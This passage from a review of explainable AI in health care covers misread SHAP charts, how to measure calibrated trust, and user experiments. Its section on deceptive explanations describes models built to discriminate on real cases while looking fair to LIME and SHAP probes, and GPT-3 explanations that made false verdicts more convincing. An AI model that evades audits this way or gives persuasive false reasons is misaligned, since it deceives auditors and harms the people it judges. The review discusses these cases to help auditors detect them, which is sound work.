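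| Explanation | Correct when the explanation contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Map of how two features affect one person's prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| "What if" statement | 53% |
| The model's own formula or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on statements where the answer was impossible to infer. Of these statements, they did best on the "what if" one, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer. "Impossible to infer" was correct for four of the eight statements each person judged, but people chose it less than twice on average.

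The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, and people rated them that way. They were also among the explanations people most often read too much into. People who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

Some participants may have used their general knowledge. Most people have heard that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and the model may well have learned the same relationship. If so, their answer was right about the model, but the chart did not show it. Relying on general knowledge becomes dangerous when a model has learned something unexpected. If a bar chart showed that asthma was important in predicting deaths from pneumonia, most readers would assume that it raised the predicted risk,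 when the model had learned the opposite.

A SHAP chart of average importance has this gap, but a SHAP waterfall chart does not. The waterfall chart omits other information, such as how accurate the model is and what would happen if a feature changed.

A reader can check a conclusion by looking for the part of the chart that supports it. Someone who says "my weight is the main problem, so the model must have used my diet" will find a bar for weight but nothing about diet. A service that tests its charts on users should include some questions whose correct answer is "the chart doesn't show this". Otherwise, it will learn whether people can read the chart but not whether they read too much into it. Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing everything an explanation omits would be practical, since the list could be very long.

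### Explanations designed to deceive

A developer can also make a bad model look good on purpose, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods rely on a model's predictions for artificial cases, so the researchers built models that discriminated by race or sex when judging real cases but not artificial ones, and the resulting explanations hid the discrimination.

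"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a hypothetical company that wants to sell a biased model and has to let customers or regulators examine it. An examiner who relied on SHAP or LIME could approve the model without learning how it treated real people. The paper's datasets concerned crime and credit rather than health, but a supplier of health models could have the same motive.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether misleading explanations would persuade people with relevant knowledge. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to advise judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not jail time or failures to appear.

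Next, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three sets of rules that approximated it. Each set matched at least 97% of the model's predictions. The researchers asked whether the students would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules that included race, gender and the facts the students wanted | 10% |
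| Rules that included none of these | 70% |
| Rules that included the facts the students wanted, but not race or gender | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is very large. The rules could match the model so closely without mentioning race or gender because other facts about a defendant can act as proxies for them. This supports Rudin's warning that an explanation can match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them.

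The students compared the factors with their own knowledge of what should matter, as advocates of explanations hope users will, but the researchers had designed the rules to pass that comparison. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Such a warning may discourage people from treating a factor as a cause, but it doesn't reveal that an important factor is missing.

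An explanation could mislead a health service without anyone intending it. Suppose a supplier tries several explanation methods and puts the one that doctors find most sensible in its brochure. Every chart may come from standard software, but the supplier chose those charts because they looked plausible. A buyer should ask which other methods the supplier tried and what they showed.

Written explanations can deceive too. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after an AI system commented on them. Some saw only a false verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by the language model GPT-3. False explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. A patient usually can't check her own predicted risk against another source,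 as people can with a headline.

Researchers have since worked on defences against attacks that fool SHAP and LIME, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one. A health service shouldn't assume that its supplier's software includes such a defence, or that a defence against one kind of attack will work against others.

Lakkaraju and Bastani found some promise in letting people question a model instead of reading one fixed explanation. Of six other students who used a tool to ask how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, only one said they would trust the model. Six students are too few to establish how well the approach works, and they had to know which questions to ask.

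An end user has almost no chance of recognising a well-disguised model from its charts. For the organisation buying it, the main warning sign is a supplier that offers explanations but won't allow independent tests on real records. The harm comes from the model's predictions for real people, so an auditor should examine those directly. If the model predicts men's risk accurately but gives women an average risk of 5% when 10% of them develop the disease, it is underestimating women's risk, whatever the SHAP chart shows.

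## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

A health service can have an accurate model, charts that match it and captions that people understand, and still not know whether the charts help users accept good predictions and reject bad ones. Asking users how much they trust the model is the easiest check, but their answers can't show whether the charts do this.

### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

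A typical questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". If the average answer rises from 4 to 5 out of 7 when people see explanations, their stated trust has increased, but the scores don't show whether the model is accurate enough to justify the increase. One rating also covers all of a model's predictions, so it can't show whether people trusted the right ones more than the wrong ones.

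People's stated trust is also a weak guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people. Explanations can also change behaviour without changing trust ratings much. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, people who saw explanations switched to the right answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

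Researchers can instead ask for a rating after every prediction and compare it with the truth. Ventura and colleagues did this with 418 UK adults, who each rated 15 predictions about skin lesions. The researchers paid a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so nobody gained by reporting high or low trust. Rating each prediction is much better than giving one overall rating, but participants struggled to distinguish between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, and they never had to act on a prediction.

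*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. About 30 studied trust, and 20 of those used questions with fixed answers, such as rating scales. Only one tracked how people's trust changed depending on whether the model's predictions were correct. Two studies covered reliance, which the reviewers defined as willingness to hand control to the system. One asked users to rate their willingness, and the other reported what users said about it.

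That count makes healthcare research look worse than it is, because the reviewers recorded some behaviour under other names. For example, 23 studies checked users' answers against the truth, and six measured how much users changed their answers after seeing an explanation. But many studies were small. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. People with medical training took part in 75 of the 82 studies, partly because the reviewers excluded studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. The review therefore provides little evidence about end users such as community health workers and patients.

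### Twelve cardiologists rate a SHAP report

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting abnormal heartbeats in recordings from a wearable device. A language model turns the SHAP values for each prediction into a short report. Twelve practising cardiologists read some of these reports and rated their agreement with five statements. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust", and nine agreed that they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

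With so few people surveyed, the share of all cardiologists who would agree about trust could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to almost 100%. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would not fix the main problem, which is that the researchers did not test the cardiologists on wrong predictions. The paper includes two sample reports, one on an abnormal beat and one on a normal beat, and the model was right about both. No comparison group saw the predictions without the reports. Nobody measured the cardiologists' trust beforehand either, so they had to judge for themselves whether it had risen.

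On the model's main test data, about 7 in every 100 of its alarms were false, and it missed 7 or 8 of every 100 abnormal beats. If it called a dangerous beat normal, a fluent report might help a cardiologist notice the error or persuade her not to look again. The survey can't show which would happen. Khalid and colleagues call the survey formative feedback rather than clinical validation. Ten of the 12 respondents found the explanation of the abnormal beat clear, which is useful to know before a proper test.

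### A study that can answer the question

A proper test randomly assigns users to three groups. One group judges cases without the model, another sees the model's predictions, and the third sees the same predictions with explanations. Comparing the last two groups shows what the explanations add, and comparing them with the first shows whether using the model improves decisions at all. Suppose explanations raise correct decisions from 60% to 65%, but people without the model get 70% right. The explanations help, but people still make worse decisions with the model than without it.

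People should judge each case before they see the model's prediction, and then give a final answer. Otherwise, if a case manager and the model both predict that a client will stop treatment, nobody can tell whether the case manager relied on the model or would have given the same answer anyway. This two-step design is now standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used it.

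Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people asked to answer before seeing the model's advice may cling to their first answer, and that in many real jobs people see the advice from the start. Users may therefore look more independent in the experiment than they would be at work. A service whose staff see the score first should add groups who also see it first, and use the group without the model to estimate what they would have decided alone.

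Researchers need to know which predictions were right, so they usually have to use past cases. For the Nigerian HIV model, these could be past clients whose records show whether they came back for more medicine. The study should also use the clinic's threshold to turn each predicted risk into advice that can be right or wrong, such as "offer extra support".

Even a well-calibrated model gives some wrong advice by chance, and users may have no way to tell which advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish these random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that a person might detect. If all the errors were random, users should follow the model whenever it is more accurate than they are. The study therefore needs some errors that users could catch, such as those caused by a mistyped body mass index or by the model lacking an important fact that the health worker knows,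 and it should report the results for these errors separately.

**Enough wrong predictions.** Suppose 30 people each judge ten cases with a model that is right 90% of the time. Only 30 of their 300 judgments will concern wrong predictions. If they accept half of those, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. If half the predictions are wrong, there are 150 such judgments, and the margin falls to 8 points. (Both margins should really be somewhat wider, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.)

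Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but they chose each participant's 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Health researchers can do the same, as long as they don't present the resulting share of correct decisions as what would happen in a clinic. They also have to consider that participants who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

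The service should test the people who will use the model, in their own language and with the time they normally have. They must also be free to reject the advice, unlike the lung screening assessor. Most experiments already use people without expertise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay users or online crowd workers. But someone judging hotel reviews for 12 cents per correct answer is a poor substitute for a community health worker who knows the family, has other homes to visit and will have to explain her decision.

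### Measuring acceptance of right and wrong predictions

Four measures summarise the results:

acceptance when right = right predictions accepted ÷ all right predictions

acceptance when wrong = wrong predictions accepted ÷ all wrong predictions

difference = acceptance when right − acceptance when wrong

share of appropriate decisions = p × acceptance when right + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance when wrong)

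Here p is the share of the model's predictions that are correct. A decision is appropriate if the user accepts a correct prediction or rejects an incorrect one.

The difference between the two acceptance rates shows how well users separate right predictions from wrong ones. It is 1 if they accept every right prediction and no wrong ones, and 0 if they accept both equally often. The doubtful and convinced case managers in the earlier example both score 0, although the convinced one follows the model much more. The discerning manager accepts 75 of 85 right predictions and 3 of 15 wrong ones, so she scores 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68.

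Now suppose that an experiment produces these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance when right | 80% | 95% |
| Acceptance when wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Appropriate decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | 74% | 80% |
| Appropriate decisions if the model is right 50% of the time | 65% | 57.5% |

With the more accurate model, the shares of appropriate decisions are:

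Without explanations: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

With explanations: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

With the less accurate one, they are:

Without explanations: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65

With explanations: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575

Users behave the same way in both cases, and the explanations halve the difference between their acceptance of right and wrong predictions. Whether the explanations appear to help depends only on the model's accuracy, p. They raise acceptance of right predictions by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 30, so the gains and losses cancel out when 0.15 × p = 0.30 × (1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. The explanations increase appropriate decisions if accuracy is above this level and reduce them if it is below.

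When a service moves a model to a new district, an explanation that passed its test where the model was right 80% of the time could do harm if the model is right only 60% of the time there, even if users react to it in the same way.

### How an average gain can hide worse discrimination

With the more accurate model, a paper could truthfully report that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 74% to 80%. But a user who accepted every prediction would also get 80%. The explanations make users as accurate as the model by getting them to reject less of its advice, and the users' own judgment does not improve on its predictions.

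Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula that separates these effects. If users accept a share A of all predictions but can't tell right from wrong, the expected share of appropriate decisions is A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p). Applied to the example, with p at 80%, it gives:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted | 74% | 92% | +18 points |
| Appropriate decisions expected from that level of acceptance alone | 64.4% | 75.2% | +10.8 points |
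| Added by telling right from wrong | 9.6 points | 4.8 points | −4.8 points |
| Appropriate decisions | 74% | 80% | +6 points |

Users gained 10.8 points by accepting more advice from a good model, but lost 4.8 points because they were worse at telling its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Someone who sees only the net gain of 6 points might wrongly conclude that the explanations helped users judge the predictions.

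Two explanations can also produce the same accuracy in opposite ways. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model is right about seven cases in ten, and users without explanations accept five of its predictions and make five correct decisions. With one explanation, they accept only three predictions, all of them right. They reject all three wrong predictions but also four right ones, so they make six correct decisions. With another explanation, they accept nine predictions, including all three wrong ones, and reject one right one, which also gives six correct decisions. A clinic that wants staff to catch the model's errors should choose the first explanation.

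*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

A smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean that users have become worse at noticing errors. When people accept nearly everything, their acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions are bound to be close together. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, accounts for this by converting each rate to a position on a bell curve before subtracting. In the example, d′ is 0.84 without explanations and 0.80 with them, so users spot errors almost as well as before and have mostly become more willing to accept predictions. The remedy may be to make them more cautious, but until then they will accept 80% of the wrong predictions.

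The value of the 6-point gain also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 predictions from the more accurate model, the explanations lead users to accept 12 more correct predictions and 6 more incorrect ones. If accepting an incorrect prediction does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanations do more harm than good.

### Counting only the cases where user and model disagree

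Acceptance rates include cases in which the user would have given the same answer without the model. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out. They compare the first and final answers in cases where the user and the model disagree at first:

relative AI reliance = times the user switches to the model's right answer ÷ times the user is wrong at first and the model is right

relative self-reliance = times the user keeps her own right answer ÷ times the user is right at first and the model is wrong

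Both range from 0 to 1, and the ideal is 1 for each. Imagine that a community health worker uses an app to decide which of 60 babies need a doctor:

| First answers | Babies | What the worker does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and app both right | 36 | Keeps her answer | 36 |
| Worker wrong, app right | 12 | Switches for 9 | 9 |
| Worker right, app wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer for 2 | 2 |
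| Worker and app both wrong | 4 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. She accepts 45 of the app's 48 right answers, or 94%, but this overstates how well she uses good advice because she had already reached 36 of those answers herself. Following the app corrected nine of her mistakes but also led her to abandon six correct decisions, so her total rose only from 44 to 47.

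A study needs to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a user who always follows the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a user who never follows it scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how one measure alone could mislead. Explanations that included similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that showed only features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

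These measures omit the four babies that the worker and the app both got wrong. The app did not cause those mistakes, but its agreement may have stopped her from asking a colleague. Acceptance when wrong includes them, so it is also worth reporting. Some studies report only how often people agree with a model or switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for who was right.

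### Checking a claim that explanations increased trust

A reader can test such a claim with these questions:

1. Did the researchers record decisions, or only ratings of trust and satisfaction? Ratings alone can't show that people judged the predictions better.
2. Did a randomly chosen comparison group see the same predictions without explanations? If not, the model itself may have produced the effect.
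3. How many wrong predictions did people see, and could they have caught any of them? If every prediction was right, more trust was bound to look like an improvement.
4. What happened to the acceptance of wrong predictions? If the paper gives only overall agreement or accuracy, people may simply have accepted more of everything.
5. Would accepting every prediction have worked just as well? If so, the users' judgment added nothing to the model.
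6. How accurate is the model where it will be used? The reader can put that figure into the formula for appropriate decisions, along with the study's two acceptance rates.
7. Were the participants like the people who will use the model, and were there enough of them? Twelve cardiologists can't stand in for a district's community health workers.

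## What controlled experiments found

On average, explanations slightly increase people's trust in a model but barely improve the accuracy of their decisions. In experiments that report results for right and wrong predictions separately, lay people often follow a prediction more closely when it comes with an explanation, even when the prediction is wrong, which may be why their accuracy barely improves.

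### Trust and accuracy across many studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combined 90 studies of how explainable AI systems are and how much people trust them into one estimate. It found a correlation of about 0.20, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The abstract describes this as moderate, but by the scale used later in the paper, anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. About 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability (the correlation squared).

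People's trust in a system may depend more on who made it than on how well it is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. A detailed breakdown of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking a profit.

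The correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and someone who already trusts a system may also rate it as easier to understand. The correlation also can't show whether the trust was deserved.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles that measured the share of decisions people got right. Every study gave separate groups of people different kinds of help with tasks that had right and wrong answers. Haag reports each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. The last column below converts this into a probability, assuming that people's scores follow a bell curve. 50% would mean no difference.

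| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Standardised difference | Chance that a random person with explanations beats a random person without |
|---|---|---|
| No help at all | 0.52 | 64% |
| Prediction alone, all studies | 0.09 | 53% |
| Prediction alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 51% |
| Prediction alone, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 53% |
| Prediction alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 58% |

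Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction, and an explanation adds little. Only four of the 33 studies in the articles were at high risk of bias. Studies were marked down for problems such as not reporting how people were assigned to groups, or excluding many participants afterwards. Without those four studies, the overall difference falls to 0.07 and just misses statistical significance.

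Feature attributions such as SHAP had a statistically significant effect of 0.11. The effect was 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples and −0.02 for "what if" statements. These three results didn't differ clearly from one another, so they are a poor reason to choose one type of explanation over another.

The two meta-analyses are compatible. If every study had compared two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, roughly four times the effect on accuracy that Haag found. The comparison is loose because the studies were so different, but trust can easily rise more than accuracy, because people who trust a model more also accept more of its wrong predictions. A single accuracy score can't show whether this happened.

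### Members of the public judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public with no medical background and separated right predictions from wrong ones. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

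Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph twice, once with a model's help and once without. The model was always right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two, which is close to its normal accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the advice. The basic version gave only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The other three versions each included either a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the prediction, a set of similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

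With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each version in percentage points:

| Version of the advice | All pictures | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

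Xu and colleagues print these changes with percent signs, but they are percentage points, so accuracy fell by 21.1 points rather than by 21.1% of its earlier level. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the written explanation should change overall accuracy by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.7 points, which matches the first column.

The four versions rank in the same order in every column. Versions that helped people more when the model was right also hurt them more when it was wrong.

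Because there were only two possible answers, people were right whenever they agreed with a correct prediction or disagreed with a wrong one, so the changes in accuracy also show changes in how often they agreed with the model. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised agreement by a further 4.8 points when the model was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong, so people became more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when they should.

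The written explanation did better overall than the prediction alone only because the model was right five times out of six. If p is the share of right predictions, the explanation's extra gains and losses cancel out when 4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.58. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right less than 58% of the time, the written explanation would leave them worse off than the prediction alone. Even the basic version would do more harm than good if the model were right less than about 63% of the time. In Zewe (2026), *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the authors, similarly attributes the overall gain to having very good models for this task.

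Some of these differences are uncertain. The four versions did not differ clearly in overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, accuracy dropped more with the written explanation, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

The text format seems to have mattered more than the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the model's prediction was right but the explanation was rated poorly, people did better with text than with heat maps (by 11.7 points) or similar pictures (by 9.2 points). In one case, the model misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the text explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This was a plausible reading of an ambiguous picture, and a lay person had little reason to doubt it.

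The experiment didn't test SHAP, and its results may not apply to SHAP charts for three reasons. The model judged pictures instead of a table of facts. GPT-4V gave reasons for a diagnosis that another model had already made, whereas SHAP's numbers come from the behaviour of the model it explains. The researchers also say their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. But participants could see the mole. Someone reading a chart of her diabetes risk can check the facts in it but can't see the disease, so she may find a wrong prediction even harder to spot.

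### Doctors given the same kinds of explanation

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without help, their first choice was right for 11.5% of the pictures, and the model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The basic version added the most, 25.8 points, and the version with a written explanation added 17.7, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any version.

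Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. In Zewe's article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

This may well be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Physicians who were right about one picture in nine could not become much less accurate. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one followed bad advice, but her score stayed the same.

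The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to rule out task difficulty as the explanation. They counted a participant as deferential if the participant was right only on pictures that the model also got right. By this measure, more students than physicians were deferential. But someone who knows little about skin disease will seldom be right where the model is wrong, even if they ignore its advice, so the measure partly reflects skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential members of the public had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

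Even if experience protects physicians, community health workers with a few weeks of training probably lack that protection. They may know more than the public about common conditions, but much less than a doctor about cases where a model's reasoning looks right but is wrong.

### SHAP and decisions about blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three forms of advice from a prediction system: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. In the trial, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery made decisions about short written cases, first on their own and again after seeing the system's advice.

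The researchers measured acceptance by how far the doctors moved towards the advice. On this scale, 0 means that a doctor kept her first answer and 1 that she adopted the system's. If she first chose 2 units of blood, the system recommended 4 and she settled on 3, she would score 0.5. The averages were:

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
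| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The clinical interpretation produced the highest acceptance in all three groups, although the differences among fellows could be due to chance. SHAP alone raised acceptance among emergency doctors from 0.43 to 0.69 but made almost no difference among doctors in surgical departments (0.48 and 0.50). Ratings of trust and usability rose along with acceptance. These results fit other clinicians' complaints that SHAP charts are hard to read, and they suggest that even doctors want an explanation of what the charts mean for the patient.

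None of these outcomes shows whether the doctors' decisions improved. Suppose a patient needs 4 units, a senior doctor chooses 4, and the system recommends 2. With an acceptance of 0.34, the doctor would end up at 3.3 units. With an acceptance of 0.73, the result for the explanation that scored best in the trial, she would end up at 2.5, so that explanation would do the most harm.

Higher acceptance is a benefit if the system is usually better than the doctors. For a patient, the equivalent of the clinical interpretation is a plain sentence about what the result means, but a patient is less able than a surgeon to notice when that sentence is based on a bad prediction.

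### SHAP and the price of used cars

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on people without special expertise and recorded what happened when a model's advice was wrong. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants saw the model's advice, and about half also saw a chart of SHAP values for a few of the car's features.

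The model was correct about 98% of the time, which would have left almost no errors to study, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear mistakes. They counted how often people abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one, and how often people corrected a wrong answer by following the model.

The charts had opposing effects on how often people abandoned right answers. People who saw the charts felt they better understood where the advice came from, and those who felt this way abandoned fewer right answers. But people who saw the charts also thought the model more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with these attitudes abandoned more right answers. The charts had no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes.

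The shift in responsibility is a particular concern for health programmes. A community health worker who sees a list of sensible reasons may feel that she does not need to think the case through and that any mistake would be the app's fault. She would then have less reason to examine the baby again.

The evidence for these separate effects is weaker than the evidence from comparing the groups. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned people to see a chart or not, but they could only measure attitudes. They did this after the 12 tasks, so someone who had followed the model might have rated it as competent to justify her choices. The experiment supports the idea that one chart can both help and mislead the same person, but it can't establish exactly how.

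### Bar charts that should have exposed an error

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues designed explanations that gave participants a fair chance to catch a system's mistakes. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. They read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

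Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. The charts looked much like SHAP charts, but the researchers had made them by hand. For the wrong scores, they shifted the bars downwards too, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both as counting against her.

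People noticed many of the errors. Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by about 15 points on average and from the wrong ones by about 27. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate, but people who saw them gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't.

The charts made people feel that they understood the system better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but their ratings of trust hardly changed.

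The researchers had expected explanations to make errors more noticeable, but an exploratory analysis found the opposite. This finding calls for some caution, although they had noted before the study that explanations might simply be convincing. The study also tested only one kind of chart, and the errors were large and always in the same direction. Still, the task was in some ways easier than a patient's, because the participants had the original CV in front of them and most had applied for jobs themselves.

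These results are less favourable than those of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with fake hotel reviews, where explanations helped people correct more of their own mistakes. Explanations may help more when they point to evidence people can judge, such as a suspicious phrase in a review. But Hunsicker and colleagues' charts also pointed to evidence people could check, and many evidently didn't check it carefully enough.

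### Specialists who gained from explanations

The best results come from specialists who saw explanations in their own professional terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant and reflected better decisions rather than higher ratings.

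An earlier study found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). The later result is more useful because it shows that accuracy can rise too.

Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some scores would have changed the second time by chance, so this doesn't prove that explanations harmed 20 of them. But a health service can't assume that an average gain of 2.8 points applies to all its staff.

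Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, looked more closely at this variation. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They did so without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with parts of images from the training data. Their average errors were:

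| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimates | 15.7 days |
| With estimates and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimates greatly improved the clinicians' performance, but the further improvement with explanations could be due to chance. Even if it was real, practice could have caused it, because the clinicians always saw the explanations last. On average, they would have done much better by copying the model's estimates.

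Some clinicians' responses changed much more than the averages did. One clinician agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate both times. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without.

Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who later said the explanations had helped were generally those who had improved. This suggests they could partly tell whether the explanations were useful, although earlier studies had found such opinions to be a poor guide to usefulness. Both conclusions are uncertain because the study had only ten participants.

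Explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but did not clearly change their trust in the model. If anything, trust fell, from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's comparisons did not match how they judged images themselves. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so this mismatch was not a good reason to trust it less.

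Sonographers also normally estimate a fetus's age from measurements, not by eye. In this experiment they were therefore closer to the position of a health worker with a new app than specialists in most experiments are. They more often relied on the model too little than too much, whereas the danger for lay people in the melanoma experiment was relying on it too much. The same kind of explanation could be worth trying in one service and risky in another, depending on whether staff already tend to rely on the model too little or too much.

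### Flu forecasts for public health staff

In *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, Hu, Han and Liu (2026) tested explanations on twelve public health practitioners, including epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers. The practitioners reviewed 30 past situations from US flu admissions data. The researchers chose periods when the data were misleading, for example because hospitals had reported late over a holiday.

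For each situation, the practitioners saw the incomplete data and forecasts from three systems. Only the researchers' own system, EpiMap-LLM, came with a reason. In two sentences, it might explain that a recent fall in admissions probably reflected late reports and that the underlying trend was still upwards. The practitioners rated each system from 1 to 5. The table also shows how well the systems predicted surges, defined as a rise in admissions of at least 20% over two weeks:

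| | Trust | Confidence to act | Surges detected | Surge warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a standard statistical method | 2.35 | 2.40 | 36% | 41% |
| ContiFormer, a neural network | 2.60 | 2.75 | 48% | 53% |
| EpiMap-LLM, with a written reason | 4.25 | 4.10 | 72% | 69% |

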